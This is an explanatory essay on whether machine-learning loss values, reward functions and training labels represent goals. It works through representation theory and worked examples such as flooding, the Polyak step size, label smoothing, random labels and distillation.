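Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about whether a loss value tells a system what to do. Some would use the word "loss" only for the calculations a computer carries out during training and the mathematical function behind them. They would stop saying that a loss function represents a goal or is aligned with one. They would also ask what it means to say that an AI wants to minimise its loss, because an AI that tries to keep a number low at one place in memory would behave very differently from one that tries to make its predictions match future data.

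One of the critics' examples is a loss function for writing good novels. Saying that the function represents this goal could mean that only a good novel would get a low loss, that the function has its minimum at the text of good novels in some idealised version of the task, or that training with it would produce a model that can write them. Any of these could be true without the others. The critics therefore recommend describing how the trained system should think and act, and then explaining why a particular kind of training would produce such a system.

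Others defend the looser way of speaking. Some find it useful to ask whether bad behaviour would get a high loss, because training tends to correct behaviour that does. Some want to keep a name for a problem that nobody can yet state precisely. Others reply that "loss function" in such discussions often includes the labels, in which case looking for a function that represents a goal partly means looking for the right labels.

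Another defence uses the example of noughts and crosses. If the reward is +1 when X wins, −1 when O wins and 0 otherwise, it seems to capture the goal of someone who wants X to win.

The advice to ask whether bad behaviour gets a high loss is good, but following it doesn't require the loss to represent anything. Heating milk removes bacteria without representing the goal of clean milk. The game is a better example of a represented goal, because the rule ranks the possible endings in the order the person prefers. But only the whole rule gives that order, because a +1 on its own could equally have come from a rule that rewards O.

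## Can a single number represent a goal?

A single number can represent a goal. When someone sets a thermostat to 20, the heating is supposed to bring the room to 20 °C. A directive needs a satisfaction condition, meaning a state of affairs that would fulfil it, so a loss value can represent a goal only if it specifies one.

If a program returns a loss of 0.61, a target of 0.61 has already been met. For the number to prescribe a goal, that goal would have to be something else, such as a particular network, the best attainable loss or just a lower loss.

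### What a loss of 0.61 leaves open

Different networks can have the same loss. In the running example, where the input is 2 and the label is 6, weights of about 2.45 and 3.55 both give a loss of 0.61, and weights of 1 and 5 both give a loss of 8. In a model with two weights, infinitely many pairs of weights can give a loss of 0.61.

Networks with the same loss can also behave differently. Suppose two classifiers sort 100 photographs of cats and dogs. The first always gives the correct animal a probability of 0.543, so its preferred answer is always right. The second gives the correct animal 0.99 in 87 photographs and 0.01 in the other 13. Both have an average cross-entropy loss of about 0.61, but the second makes 13 mistakes.

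This objection is not decisive, because many goals can be met in more than one way. For example, any packet of butter satisfies a shopping list that says "butter". But further training is meant to improve on networks with a loss of 0.61, so those networks are unlikely to be the goal that the number represents.

The number also doesn't show how much improvement is possible. Suppose a data set contains 100 copies of one blurry photograph, and people have labelled 70 of them "cat" and 30 "dog". The network gives the same output for every copy, so it can't match all the labels.

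| Probability of cat | Loss if the label is "cat" | Loss if the label is "dog" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.765 |

The network does best by giving "cat" a probability of 0.7. Its average loss is then −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.611 nats (the unit for losses calculated with natural logarithms), which is the lowest any network can achieve on these labels. With clear photographs and consistent labels, the loss could get close to zero, and 0.61 would be only slightly better than the 0.69 a network gets by always answering 50–50.

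A defender could reply that every loss value prescribes zero, even where zero is out of reach. Millikan allows for desires that nobody could satisfy, so the reply is coherent. But zero is special only because of how engineers wrote the loss function. Adding a constant to the function changes its lowest value without affecting ordinary training. The units are also conventional, since switching from natural logarithms to base 2 changes a loss of 0.611 to 0.881.

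The objection that units are conventional is easier to answer than the 70–30 example. A temperature of 20 °C is the same as 68 °F, and both readings are informative to anyone who knows the scale. In the 70–30 example, someone could know the scale perfectly and still not know whether a loss of 0.61 can be reduced.

### What does a reward of 7 mean?

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) similarly ask what a reward of "7" means. They distinguish a goal's syntax (the form of its representation and the rules for combining its parts) from its semantics (what it represents). On their account, rewards are syntax. The standard approach adds up the rewards that a policy, or way of choosing actions, is expected to receive, usually giving later rewards less weight. These totals rank the policies, and the meaning of the rewards is this preference ordering.

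Their argument relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If someone's preferences among gambles meet certain conditions, numbers called utilities can represent them, and the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility. The utilities are unique only up to a positive affine transformation, so multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each doesn't change the preferences they represent.

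For example, suppose someone assigns a utility of 10 to an apple, 4 to a banana and 0 to chocolate. A coin flip between the apple and the chocolate averages 5, so this person prefers it to a guaranteed banana. If we double every utility and add 3, the values become 23, 11 and 3. The coin flip now averages 13, which is still more than the banana's 11, so the person's preferences haven't changed even though the numbers have. Taking square roots, which is not an affine transformation, would instead give about 3.2, 2 and 0. The order of the three foods would be the same, but the coin flip would average only 1.6, so the person would now prefer the banana.

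Abel and Ho extend this point to rewards. Even the pattern of rewards can change without changing the goal. They give the example of a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, also aims to beat her previous day's time. If she rewards herself for improving but doesn't penalize herself for getting slower, her best strategy is to slow down and improve repeatedly. With a suitable penalty for slowing down, her best strategy is the same as it would be without the extra rewards.

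Only some of this carries over to training, because the size of a reward or loss can affect what a system learns even if preferences do not depend on it. In the running example, multiplying the loss by 10 sent w to 9 instead of 1.8. Abel and Ho's argument shows that a lone 7 does not determine a preference, but it does not rule out this effect on learning.

### Goals that a reward function cannot express

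If the meaning of rewards is an ordering, one can ask which orderings rewards can express. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies this question for Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest experience. In its setup, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind and uses rewards to convey it to a learner, Bob. In the simplest case, the task is a set of acceptable policies, and the rewards express it if every acceptable policy earns more than every unacceptable one.

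"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that some sets of acceptable policies cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function. In one example, with two states and two actions, the agent has to choose each action in exactly one state. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms, each with a lamp, and its owner wants exactly one lamp on. Let the reward be *a* for turning the first lamp on and *b* for leaving it off, and *c* and *d* for the same choices in the second room.

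- The acceptable policies earn a + d and b + c.
- The unacceptable policies earn a + c and b + d.

Both pairs add up to a + b + c + d, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the owner picks. DeepMind (2021) gives another example, a robot that may circle an obstacle in either direction as long as it keeps going the same way. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on the robot's previous direction, but a Markov reward can't depend on that.

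The original theorem says only that some finite environments contain such a task. Abel and Ho restate it as though all of them did, which is false. In an environment with a single state, for example, Alice can give 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest. But when Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, they found that in nearly all their settings some of the sets were impossible to express. They also showed that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function works in all of them.

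The lamp problem disappears if the reward can depend on the past. The owner could give 1 if the second lamp differs from the first and 0 otherwise. Rewards made up of several numbers also help. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that they can pick out every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. In the lamp example, one number could count the lamps that are on and another the lamps that are off, and a policy would be acceptable only if both counts reached 1.

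Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when a Markov reward is enough. The reward hypothesis holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference among histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and among gambles over them. They prove that a Markov reward can represent such a preference if and only if it meets five conditions:

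- **Completeness:** Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** Anyone who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to chocolate also prefers apples to chocolate.
- **Independence:** Anyone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a chance of an apple to the same chance of a banana, if the alternative prize is the same.
- **Continuity:** If a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
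- **Temporal γ-indifference:** Putting the same event before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor, γ, which is between 0 and 1 and depends only on that event.

The first four conditions are von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and they are enough to represent a goal if the reward may depend on the whole history. The fifth makes a Markov reward possible. Under all five, the rewards are unique up to multiplication by a positive number. Adding a constant to every reward can change the goal, because the constant is added more times in a longer history. If each step has a reward of −1, a two-step route is better than a five-step route, but adding 2 to every reward makes the five-step route better.

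Some of these conditions are controversial. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that completeness rules out goals involving values that cannot be compared, as some philosophers believe of happiness and justice. Independence rules out some attitudes to risk. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines tasks that involve risk, several objectives, or both what an agent does and what it could do.

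These results all concern reward functions, which assign numbers to many possible experiences. As in the noughts and crosses example, only the whole function ranks outcomes. The same is true of losses. With a label of 6, the squared-error function ranks an output of 6 first, 5 and 7 equal below it, and 2 and 10 equal further down. That ranking could plausibly represent a goal, but the single value of 8 that the function returns for an output of 2 doesn't rank any outputs.

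### Can the scale supply the missing content?

The case for the single number begins with the fact that a number usually belongs to a range of possible values. A fuel gauge's needle at the halfway mark represents half a tank only because other positions represent other amounts. Millikan holds that all signals must belong to a system in which changes in the signal correspond to changes in what it represents. *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement* (Shea, 2013) illustrates this with the honeybee's dance. Turning the dance 10 degrees further from the vertical corresponds to nectar 10 degrees further from the direction of the sun. A dance at exactly 84 degrees would represent a direction even if no bee had ever danced at that angle.

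A loss of 0.61 can have content in the same way as a fuel gauge reading. On a given scale, it represents a certain distance from the labels, and 0.62 represents a slightly greater one. This also answers part of the argument from many networks, because a loss can represent a distance without identifying the network, just as a gauge can show half a tank without identifying the car.

Shea doubts that the mapping explains anything, because mappings are too easy to find. Suppose one waggle in a bee's dance stands for 300 metres, two for 150 and three for 100. We could scramble the code so that one waggle stood for 75 metres, two for 300 and three for 60. If the bees that watched the dance had flown those distances and found nectar there, the scrambled code would have been the right one. The consumer's response determines the content, and the mapping follows from that.

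Applied to loss values, Shea's point raises the question of what a consumer does differently at 8 and at 0.61. An engineer draws different conclusions from a loss of 8 than from a loss of 0.61, which supports a descriptive reading. For a directive reading, different loss values must correspond to different instructions, as dances with two and three waggles send bees to different places. But if every loss value means "reduce the loss", the instruction is the same at 8 and at 0.61.

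Shea allows that some consumers exploit a mapping directly. Someone who measures several routes on a city map and takes the shortest relies on distances on paper matching distances on the ground. MeZO, a method that updates weights using the difference between two losses, does something similar, but it needs two numbers to do so.

### "Less of this"

An instruction to reduce something does not have to specify an end point. Barlassina and Khan Hayward argue in *More of me! Less of me!* (2019) that unpleasant experiences carry such instructions. On their theory, a pain feels bad because it includes the command "Less of me!", which is satisfied when the person has less of that experience.

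The command "less of this" leaves open how to achieve it. In one imagined case, an animal has an injured ankle. Walking normally hurts, so it tries different gaits and keeps the one that hurts least. Later, it finds that sleeping in a certain position helps. No fixed list of movements could cover every injury, but the command applies to all of them. It would also pass Ward's test, since it can lead to the same outcome through different behaviours.

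Barlassina and Khan Hayward do not discuss loss values, but their idea fits a simple trial-and-error training method. The program makes a random change to the weights, keeps it if the loss falls and undoes it otherwise. In the running example, the loss at w = 1 is 8. Changing w to 1.5 gives a loss of 4.5, so the program keeps the change. Changing w to 5.2 would give a loss of 9.68, so the program would undo it. Here a stored loss of 8 has a definite satisfaction condition, which is a loss below 8. The program needs no information about the best attainable loss.

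The condition is very easy to meet, however. A loss of 7.999 would satisfy it, and 7.999 would then become the new number to beat. This is more a direction of improvement than a goal in the ordinary sense of something one can finish. Some researchers are content with that. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* quotes a textbook passage in which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe a reinforcement learning agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives", whether or not it ever reaches the maximum.

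It is also unclear what pain commands less of. Martínez (2021), in *Imperative Transparency*, objects that it is hard to see how a signal could acquire the function of getting rid of itself. He compares such a signal to the Ultimate Machine, a device that only switched itself off. Avoiding pain helped animals survive only when it also protected their bodies. Martínez concludes that pain commands people to deal with bodily damage, and that "Avoid that bodily harm!" is just as general as "Less of me!".

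His objection is even more convincing for losses. Engineers can halve any loss by dividing the loss function by two. The 8 becomes a 4, but the network is no better. Nobody would keep a training method that lowered losses this way, so if a loss value carries a comparative command, the command is to reduce the distance between the network's outputs and the labels, not the number itself. Lowering the number was useful in the trial-and-error program because it reduced that distance.

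### Holding the loss at a chosen level

Some procedures do contain an explicit target for the loss. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, introduced one called flooding. A large network can learn to classify all its training examples correctly, after which further training continues to push the loss towards zero. The network then becomes overconfident and does worse on new examples. Flooding prevents this by replacing the loss J with

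|J − b| + b

where b is the flood level, a positive number that engineers choose. When J is above b, training lowers the loss as usual. When J is below b, the slope changes sign and training raises the loss.

With a flood level of 2 and a step size of 0.1, the running example goes as follows:

| Updates so far | w | Original loss | Next update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | Lowers the loss |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.88 | Lowers the loss |
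| 2 | 2.28 | 1.04 | Raises the loss |
| 3 | 1.99 | 2.03 | Lowers the loss |
| 4 | 2.40 | 0.73 | Raises the loss |
| 5 | 2.15 | 1.43 | Raises the loss |

Unlike ordinary back-propagation, this procedure needs the loss value, because the program has to check whether that value is above or below 2. Adding 100 to J without changing b would affect training, because the loss would never fall below the flood level.

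As with generative adversarial networks, the same value can lead to opposite updates: training raises a loss of 1.04 when the flood level is 2, but would lower it if the level were 0.5. Many networks share the target loss, but that is not a problem here. Ishida and colleagues expect the weights to wander among networks with similar losses until they reach a region where small changes to the weights barely change the loss, which the researchers think helps with new examples. In their experiments, flooding did improve performance on new data.

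### Measuring the gap to the best loss

The Polyak step size, which the mathematician Boris Polyak proposed in 1969, compares the loss with a different level. *New Results on the Polyak Stepsize* (2025) gives the rule as

step size = (current loss − lowest possible loss) ÷ (size of the gradient)²

In the running example, the lowest possible loss is 0, so the first step size is (8 − 0) ÷ 8² = 0.125. The update moves w from 1 to 1 + 0.125 × 8 = 2. The loss would reach zero there if it kept falling at its initial rate of 8 per unit of w, but the curve flattens, so the loss at w = 2 is 2. The next updates take w to 2.5 and 2.75.

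*Stochastic Polyak Step-size for SGD* (2020) explains why the rule works for convex functions, which are roughly bowl-shaped. The squared distance from the best weights after a step is at most

old squared distance − 2 × step size × gap + (step size)² × (size of the gradient)²

where the gap is the difference between the current loss and the lowest possible one. Polyak's rule picks the step size that makes this limit as small as possible. In the example, the old squared distance is 4 and the limit is 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. The actual result is better, because w = 2 is only 1 away from the best weight.

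This is the clearest case in which different loss values call for different responses. For a gradient of a given size, a larger gap between the loss and its lowest possible value produces a larger step. But the rule depends on getting that lowest value right, which is 0.611 in the example of the blurry photograph. Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.71, slightly above the ideal 0.7, so that the loss is also 0.611 to three decimals, and training adjusts the difference between the network's scores for "cat" and "dog". With the correct minimum, the rule changes this difference by about 0.02. If an engineer enters 0 instead, the rule changes it by about 61, and the probability of "cat" falls to practically zero.

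The Polyak step size rule uses the lowest possible loss, which engineers often don't know. The rule is popular for problems where they do, such as finding a point that meets several constraints at once, where a suitable loss is zero if the point meets them all. *Revisiting the Polyak step size* (2019) shows that a lower bound on the minimum can be enough, using a method that needs only a logarithmic factor more updates.

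### Is the goal the number or the level?

With flooding, the program compares the current loss with the flood level. Both can be the same number, such as 0.61. Like the two grocery lists, they then differ only in how the program uses them. When the loss is above or below the level, the program changes the weights to bring the loss closer to the level and leaves the level alone. The flood level therefore works like a shopping list or a thermostat setting, and the loss works like an inventory or a thermometer reading.

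The flood level also does well on Ward's test. The program can keep the loss near 2 by raising or lowering the weight, and a small change in the level slightly shifts where the loss settles. Someone who divides behaviour coarsely could still object, as with the residual, that the program follows one formula throughout. But the flood level is the best candidate in these examples for a number that represents a target.

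The lowest possible loss in Polyak's rule is a different kind of number from the flooding level, although it can have a similar effect. Suppose an engineer wrongly enters 4 as the minimum in the running example. The first update takes w to 1.5, where the loss is 4.5, and later steps shrink as the loss approaches 4. With flooding, the engineer wants training to settle near the chosen level, but here it settles near 4 because of a mistake, since the rule works as intended only if no lower loss is possible. The 4 determines where training stops, but it is still a false description of what the network can achieve.

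Ordinary training has neither number, so its loss values can't represent a goal by being compared with one. Even an explicit level only partly specifies a goal for the network. If engineers changed the label in the flooding example from 6 to 10 and kept the level at 2, the weight would settle around 4 instead of 2.

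## What do the labels contribute?

Changing the label in the running example changes where training ends. The input is 2, and with the same loss function and update rule, training takes the weight to 3 if the label is 6 and to 5 if the label is 10. It is therefore natural to look for a target in the labels.

A label such as "cat" usually starts as a description. An annotator looks at a photograph and records what it shows. A training program later treats that record as the output the network should produce.

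### When a label is an inventory

An annotator who finds that a photograph labelled "cat" shows a dog corrects the label, as Anscombe's detective corrects his inventory when it doesn't match the shopper's basket. A training program changes the network to fit the label even when the label is wrong, which is closer to the shopper changing what is in the basket to match the shopping list.

The comparison with Anscombe's lists is imperfect because both lists concern the same groceries, whereas the annotator compares the label with a photograph and the program compares it with an output. A label can therefore misdescribe the photograph and still be a usable target.

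A label can also lose one of its roles. If an engineer moves the photograph from the training data to a test set, the training program no longer adjusts the network to fit its label. The engineer uses the label only to check whether the network's answer is right.

During training, the label looks like one of Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe and direct at once. It would describe the photograph as showing a cat and direct the program to give "cat" a high probability for it, and the program goes from label to update without any inference. Whether the label really describes anything depends on what uses it, which Millikan calls the consumer. The update rule works equally well whether or not the picture shows a cat, so for that consumer the label only directs. The label also describes when the consumer is the whole training procedure, because the procedure's success normally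 depends on the labels being right.

### What annotators record

What a label describes also depends on the annotators' instructions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of labelling material that people disagree about, such as hate speech. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own opinions, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply a single view set out in guidelines, such as a social media company's content policy.

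To compare the two, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement partly with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
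| Descriptive | Does the annotator personally find the post hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but agreed no more than the descriptive group did. The prescriptive group's agreement therefore seems to have come from the detailed guidelines rather than the wording of the question.

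A descriptive label of "hateful" records how one annotator feels about a post, so two annotators can give opposite labels without either being mistaken. A prescriptive label records whether the post meets the criteria in the guidelines, so opposite labels mean that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. "Prescriptive" here refers to the annotators' instructions, and a program can train a network on either kind. If 12 of 20 annotators find a post hateful and the data set keeps only the majority label, training moves the network towards an answer that the other eight reject.

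Guidelines usually get little attention once the labels exist. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record the guidelines each label is based on, which would make it easier to check later whether the label is a correct description.

Asking about facts can also produce different labels from asking about a rule that depends on those facts, as Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found. They wrote four simple codes, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features. For each code they collected 2,000 images or texts, and 20 people labelled each item under each of two conditions:

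- In the descriptive condition, people did not see the code and said whether each feature was present. The researchers counted the item as a violation for anyone who found at least one.
- In the normative condition, people read the code, said whether the item violated it and then selected the features that justified their answer.

Labels from the descriptive condition produced more violations under all four codes, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference remained in a further descriptive condition in which people were told what the features were for, such as deciding whether a dog would suit a small indoor space.

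Suppose 12 of 20 people call a dog large, but only 8 of another 20 say that it breaks a rule against large dogs. If the majority decides, the question about size gives the target "violation" and the question about the rule gives "no violation". Balagopalan and colleagues trained networks on both kinds of label and tested them against people's direct judgments about violations. The networks trained on descriptive labels, the kind that come from questions like the one about size, were less accurate and predicted too many violations. Their accuracy dropped about as much as it would from adding 20 to 40 per cent label noise.

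One explanation they offer is that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. They leave open whether it is better to establish the facts first or to judge directly, so the descriptive labels are not simply wrong, but they are the wrong labels for a network that is supposed to judge as people do. The training program uses both sets of labels to direct updates in the same way, regardless of what the labels describe.

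### A useful target that is a poor description

In label smoothing, engineers deliberately make the target a worse description. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced the method for image classifiers. An ordinary label for a cat gives "cat" a probability of 1 and every other category 0. Smoothing replaces this with

new target = (1 − ε) × old target + ε ÷ K

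where K is the number of categories and ε is a small number that engineers choose. With three categories and ε = 0.15, the target for a picture of a cat becomes 0.90 for cat, 0.05 for dog and 0.05 for horse.

The ordinary target makes the network overconfident. A softmax gives a probability of exactly 1 only if the score for "cat" is infinitely far above the others, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. With the smoothed target, training can instead lower the score for the correct class. Suppose the picture shows a cat and the network gives cat 0.97, dog 0.02 and horse 0.01. The gradient with respect to the scores is the output minus the target. With the ordinary target it is −0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, so the update raises the score for cat. With the smoothed target it is 0.07, −0.03 and −0.04, so the update lowers the score for cat.

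On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, smoothing with ε = 0.1 reduced the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, report that smoothing also makes language models less overconfident after they are trained to follow instructions, with almost no effect on accuracy. The reduction in overconfidence was much smaller for small models with large vocabularies.

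Read as a description, the smoothed label gives a 10 per cent chance that the picture shows a dog or a horse. Nobody involved believes this, and the figure is the same for a clear picture of a cat as for a blurred one. The label works well as a target because it helps to produce a better network.

The same three numbers can also describe something accurately. If 20 people look at a picture and 18 choose cat, one dog and one horse, 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 record their judgments. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) built such labels from 511,400 judgments of 10,000 small images, about 51 per image. They trained eight types of network on these labels and on ordinary ones. The human labels raised average accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 per cent on images similar to the training set, and from 49.4 to 51.4 per cent on much less similar ones,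 such as zebras that the network was supposed to classify as horses. Peterson and colleagues attribute the improvement to the match with human uncertainty, not merely to spreading probability over several categories. A target can therefore work better when it is also an accurate description, though it doesn't have to be one.

Some targets are useful in training even though they could not describe anything, because they are not probabilities. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *To Smooth or Not?* that a negative label-smoothing parameter ε can help when many labels are wrong. With three categories and ε = −0.3, the target for the labelled category is 1.2 and the targets for the other two are −0.1. No softmax can produce these values.

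A case with two categories shows why such targets can work. Suppose 20 per cent of labels are wrong in each direction, and the best ε for correct labels would be 0.1. For wrong labels at a rate e, Wei and colleagues derive the best value as

ε = (0.1 − 2e) ÷ (1 − 2e)

which is −0.5 here. A picture labelled "cat" then has a target of 1.25 for cat, and a picture labelled "dog" has a target of −0.25 for cat. Among pictures that really show cats, 80 per cent have the first target and 20 per cent the second, so the average is 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × (−0.25) = 0.95. That is exactly the target that smoothing would give if every label were correct.

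The labels are useful because together they lead to an output of 0.95, which none of them specifies. One could say that each label on its own directs the network towards something impossible. If there is an instruction here that the network can satisfy, it belongs to many labels and to the rule that combines them.

### Labels that describe nothing

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, used labels that no longer described the images. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a random one. They then trained several standard networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels. The table gives results for three of the networks, trained without techniques such as random cropping that usually improve performance on new images.

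| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | True | 100% | 76.07% |
| Small AlexNet | Random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Simple network with three hidden layers | True | 100% | 52.39% |
| Simple network with three hidden layers | Random | 100% | 10.48% |

The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, but their answers on new images were no better than guessing. Training took only slightly longer than with true labels. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network reached 95.2 per cent training accuracy on random labels. Networks could even fit labels for images made of random pixels.

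When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all the labels, and test error rose steadily as the proportion of random labels increased. A label therefore directs training just as effectively when it is unrelated to the picture.

Random labels are better understood as directing training without describing the pictures at all. A defender of the pushmi-pullyu reading could reply that they do describe the pictures, but falsely, as a hen's mistaken call falsely describes bare ground as food. This is true of labels that a tired annotator gets wrong. But a hen's call comes from a mechanism whose function is to call when there is food, whereas a random number generator does not have the function of matching labels to pictures. With ten categories, about one random label in ten will be correct by chance, and it would be odd to say that those labels report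 what the pictures show.

A network trained on random labels can still learn useful features that the labels don't specify. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes experiments in which networks were trained on randomly labelled images and then on different images with real or random labels. The first stage sometimes helped the second, because the networks had learned properties of the images themselves. It could also hurt, because the later layers had specialised in the first task.

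### When the target is another model's output

In distillation, a large network called the teacher supplies the labels for a smaller one, the student. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, train the student on all the teacher's probabilities, not just its most probable answer. They first divide the teacher's scores by a number called the temperature, which makes the probabilities more even. If the scores for cat, dog and horse are 5, 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. At a temperature of 5, they are 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19.

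Converting the teacher's scores for a picture into probabilities at two different temperatures gives two different sets of numbers. Both accurately reflect the scores, but they can't both give the chance that the picture shows a cat. Engineers choose the temperature that makes the student learn best. The labels therefore describe the teacher, and they can do so accurately even where the teacher is wrong about the picture.

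The smaller probabilities in a teacher model's output contain useful information. A teacher might assign one handwritten 2 a probability of being a 3 that is a thousand times higher than its probability of being a 7, and do the reverse for another 2. In one experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student model's training data. After they corrected the student's general bias against the label "3", it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what 3s look like from the probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

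Distillation is meant to produce an accurate student, but matching its targets, the teacher's outputs, more closely can make the student less accurate. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained students to imitate teachers of the same design. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of images in 100 categories, the student was sometimes more accurate than the teacher. A perfect copy would make the same mistakes as the teacher, so the student must have failed to match its targets. When Stanton and colleagues added training data, the student agreed with the teacher more often but became less accurate. With a stronger teacher made up of three networks, agreement and accuracy increased together.

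Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found a similar separation in language models. Distillation improved the smallest models' average performance by up to 10 per cent, but on mathematical problems the students' performance had no statistically significant correlation with how often they agreed with their teachers.

A label can be read as an instruction to give the teacher's output or to be accurate. The first reading fits the update rule, which responds to every departure from the teacher. However, it implies that the more accurate students in these experiments did not follow the instruction, even though the engineers were pleased with the result. The second reading fits the engineers' reasons for using distillation, but it means the labels only indirectly indicate what to do.

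### When the target is the next word

When a language model learns from existing text, the labels are words that people wrote for other purposes. Suppose someone wrote online that the capital of Australia is Sydney. In training, "Sydney" becomes the target for the words before it. The label correctly records what the person wrote, although the claim about Australia is false. Training makes "Sydney" more likely after those words whether or not the claim is true.

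The writer may have wanted to inform readers, but did not intend to instruct a network. The word becomes a target because a program splits the text into inputs and labels. Huang and colleagues describe a later stage of training in which each example consists of an instruction and a response, and the loss covers only the words of the response. A word in the instruction is then only an input, although the same word would have been a target when the model was learning from ordinary text.

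Many sentences also have several reasonable continuations, such as "tea" or "coffee" after "She poured a cup of". As with the blurry photograph that some people labelled "cat" and others "dog", the network does best by matching the proportions in the data, which no single label specifies.

### Does a label direct anything by itself?

A label can be directive even though it has no effect until an update rule uses it, just as a shopping list in a drawer is still a shopping list. On Millikan's theory, a directive needs a consumer with the right function, but that consumer need not always be active.

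A more serious problem is that the rest of the program determines whether training moves the output towards the label or away from it. Wei and colleagues discuss peer loss, which takes the loss for a picture's own label and subtracts the loss for a label drawn at random. If the random label is "dog", the subtracted part pushes the output away from "dog", even though the first part pushes the output towards "dog" when that is the picture's own label.

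When labels for the same input conflict, the output that training should produce depends on the loss function as well as the labels. Suppose an input occurs three times, with labels of 1, 1 and 10. With squared error, the best output is the mean, 4. With absolute error, it is the median, 1.

These cases support the view that directive content belongs to the label, the comparison and the update together. But a thermostat setting also depends on the rest of the thermostat, and we still say that the setting represents the target temperature, because changing it alone changes the temperature the room settles at. The label has the same role in ordinary supervised training. In the running example, raising the label from 6 to 6.1 moves the final weight from 3 to 3.05.

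The label also passes Ward's test more clearly than the residual did. The test requires that a directive state be able to produce the same outcome through different behaviours. In the model that multiplies inputs of 2 and 1 by weights of 0.5 and 1, training with a label of 6 changes the weights to 2.1 and 1.8. If engineers freeze the first weight, training changes the second to 5, and the output is again 6. Each residual lasts for only one update, so it could not account for this compensation by itself. The label stays the same throughout, and the program keeps comparing the output with it until they match.

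So there is a good case that the label represents a target, given an update rule that moves outputs towards it. The target is an output of 6 for this input.

### From one input to new inputs

Engineers rarely care about a model's outputs for the training inputs, because they already have the labels for those. Hinton and colleagues point out that models are usually trained to do well on the training data, although users really want them to do well on new data. A program that stored every training picture with its label would give the correct label for all of them but be useless for any other picture.

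Statistical learning theory separates these two kinds of success. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of predicting from colour and softness whether a mango is good. The empirical error is the share of mangoes already tried that the classifier gets wrong. The true risk is the probability that it is wrong about a mango drawn at random from the same source. A training program can calculate only the empirical error. In the random-label experiment, the small Inception network had an empirical error of 0 and an error on new images of about 90 per cent.

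One could reply that labels are samples from something more general. Butlin quotes a textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an unknown function generates the labels and the task is to find a function that approximates it. On this definition, the unknown function is the real target and each label is a report of one of its values. The label's descriptive role then matters more, since a false report is poor evidence about the function.

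But the reports do not determine the function. If an input of 2 has the label 6, the rule could be "multiply by 3", "add 4" or "square it and add 2". For an input of 5, these give 15, 9 and 27. The model in the running example can only multiply, so it would answer 15, but that is because of how engineers built it, not because of the label.

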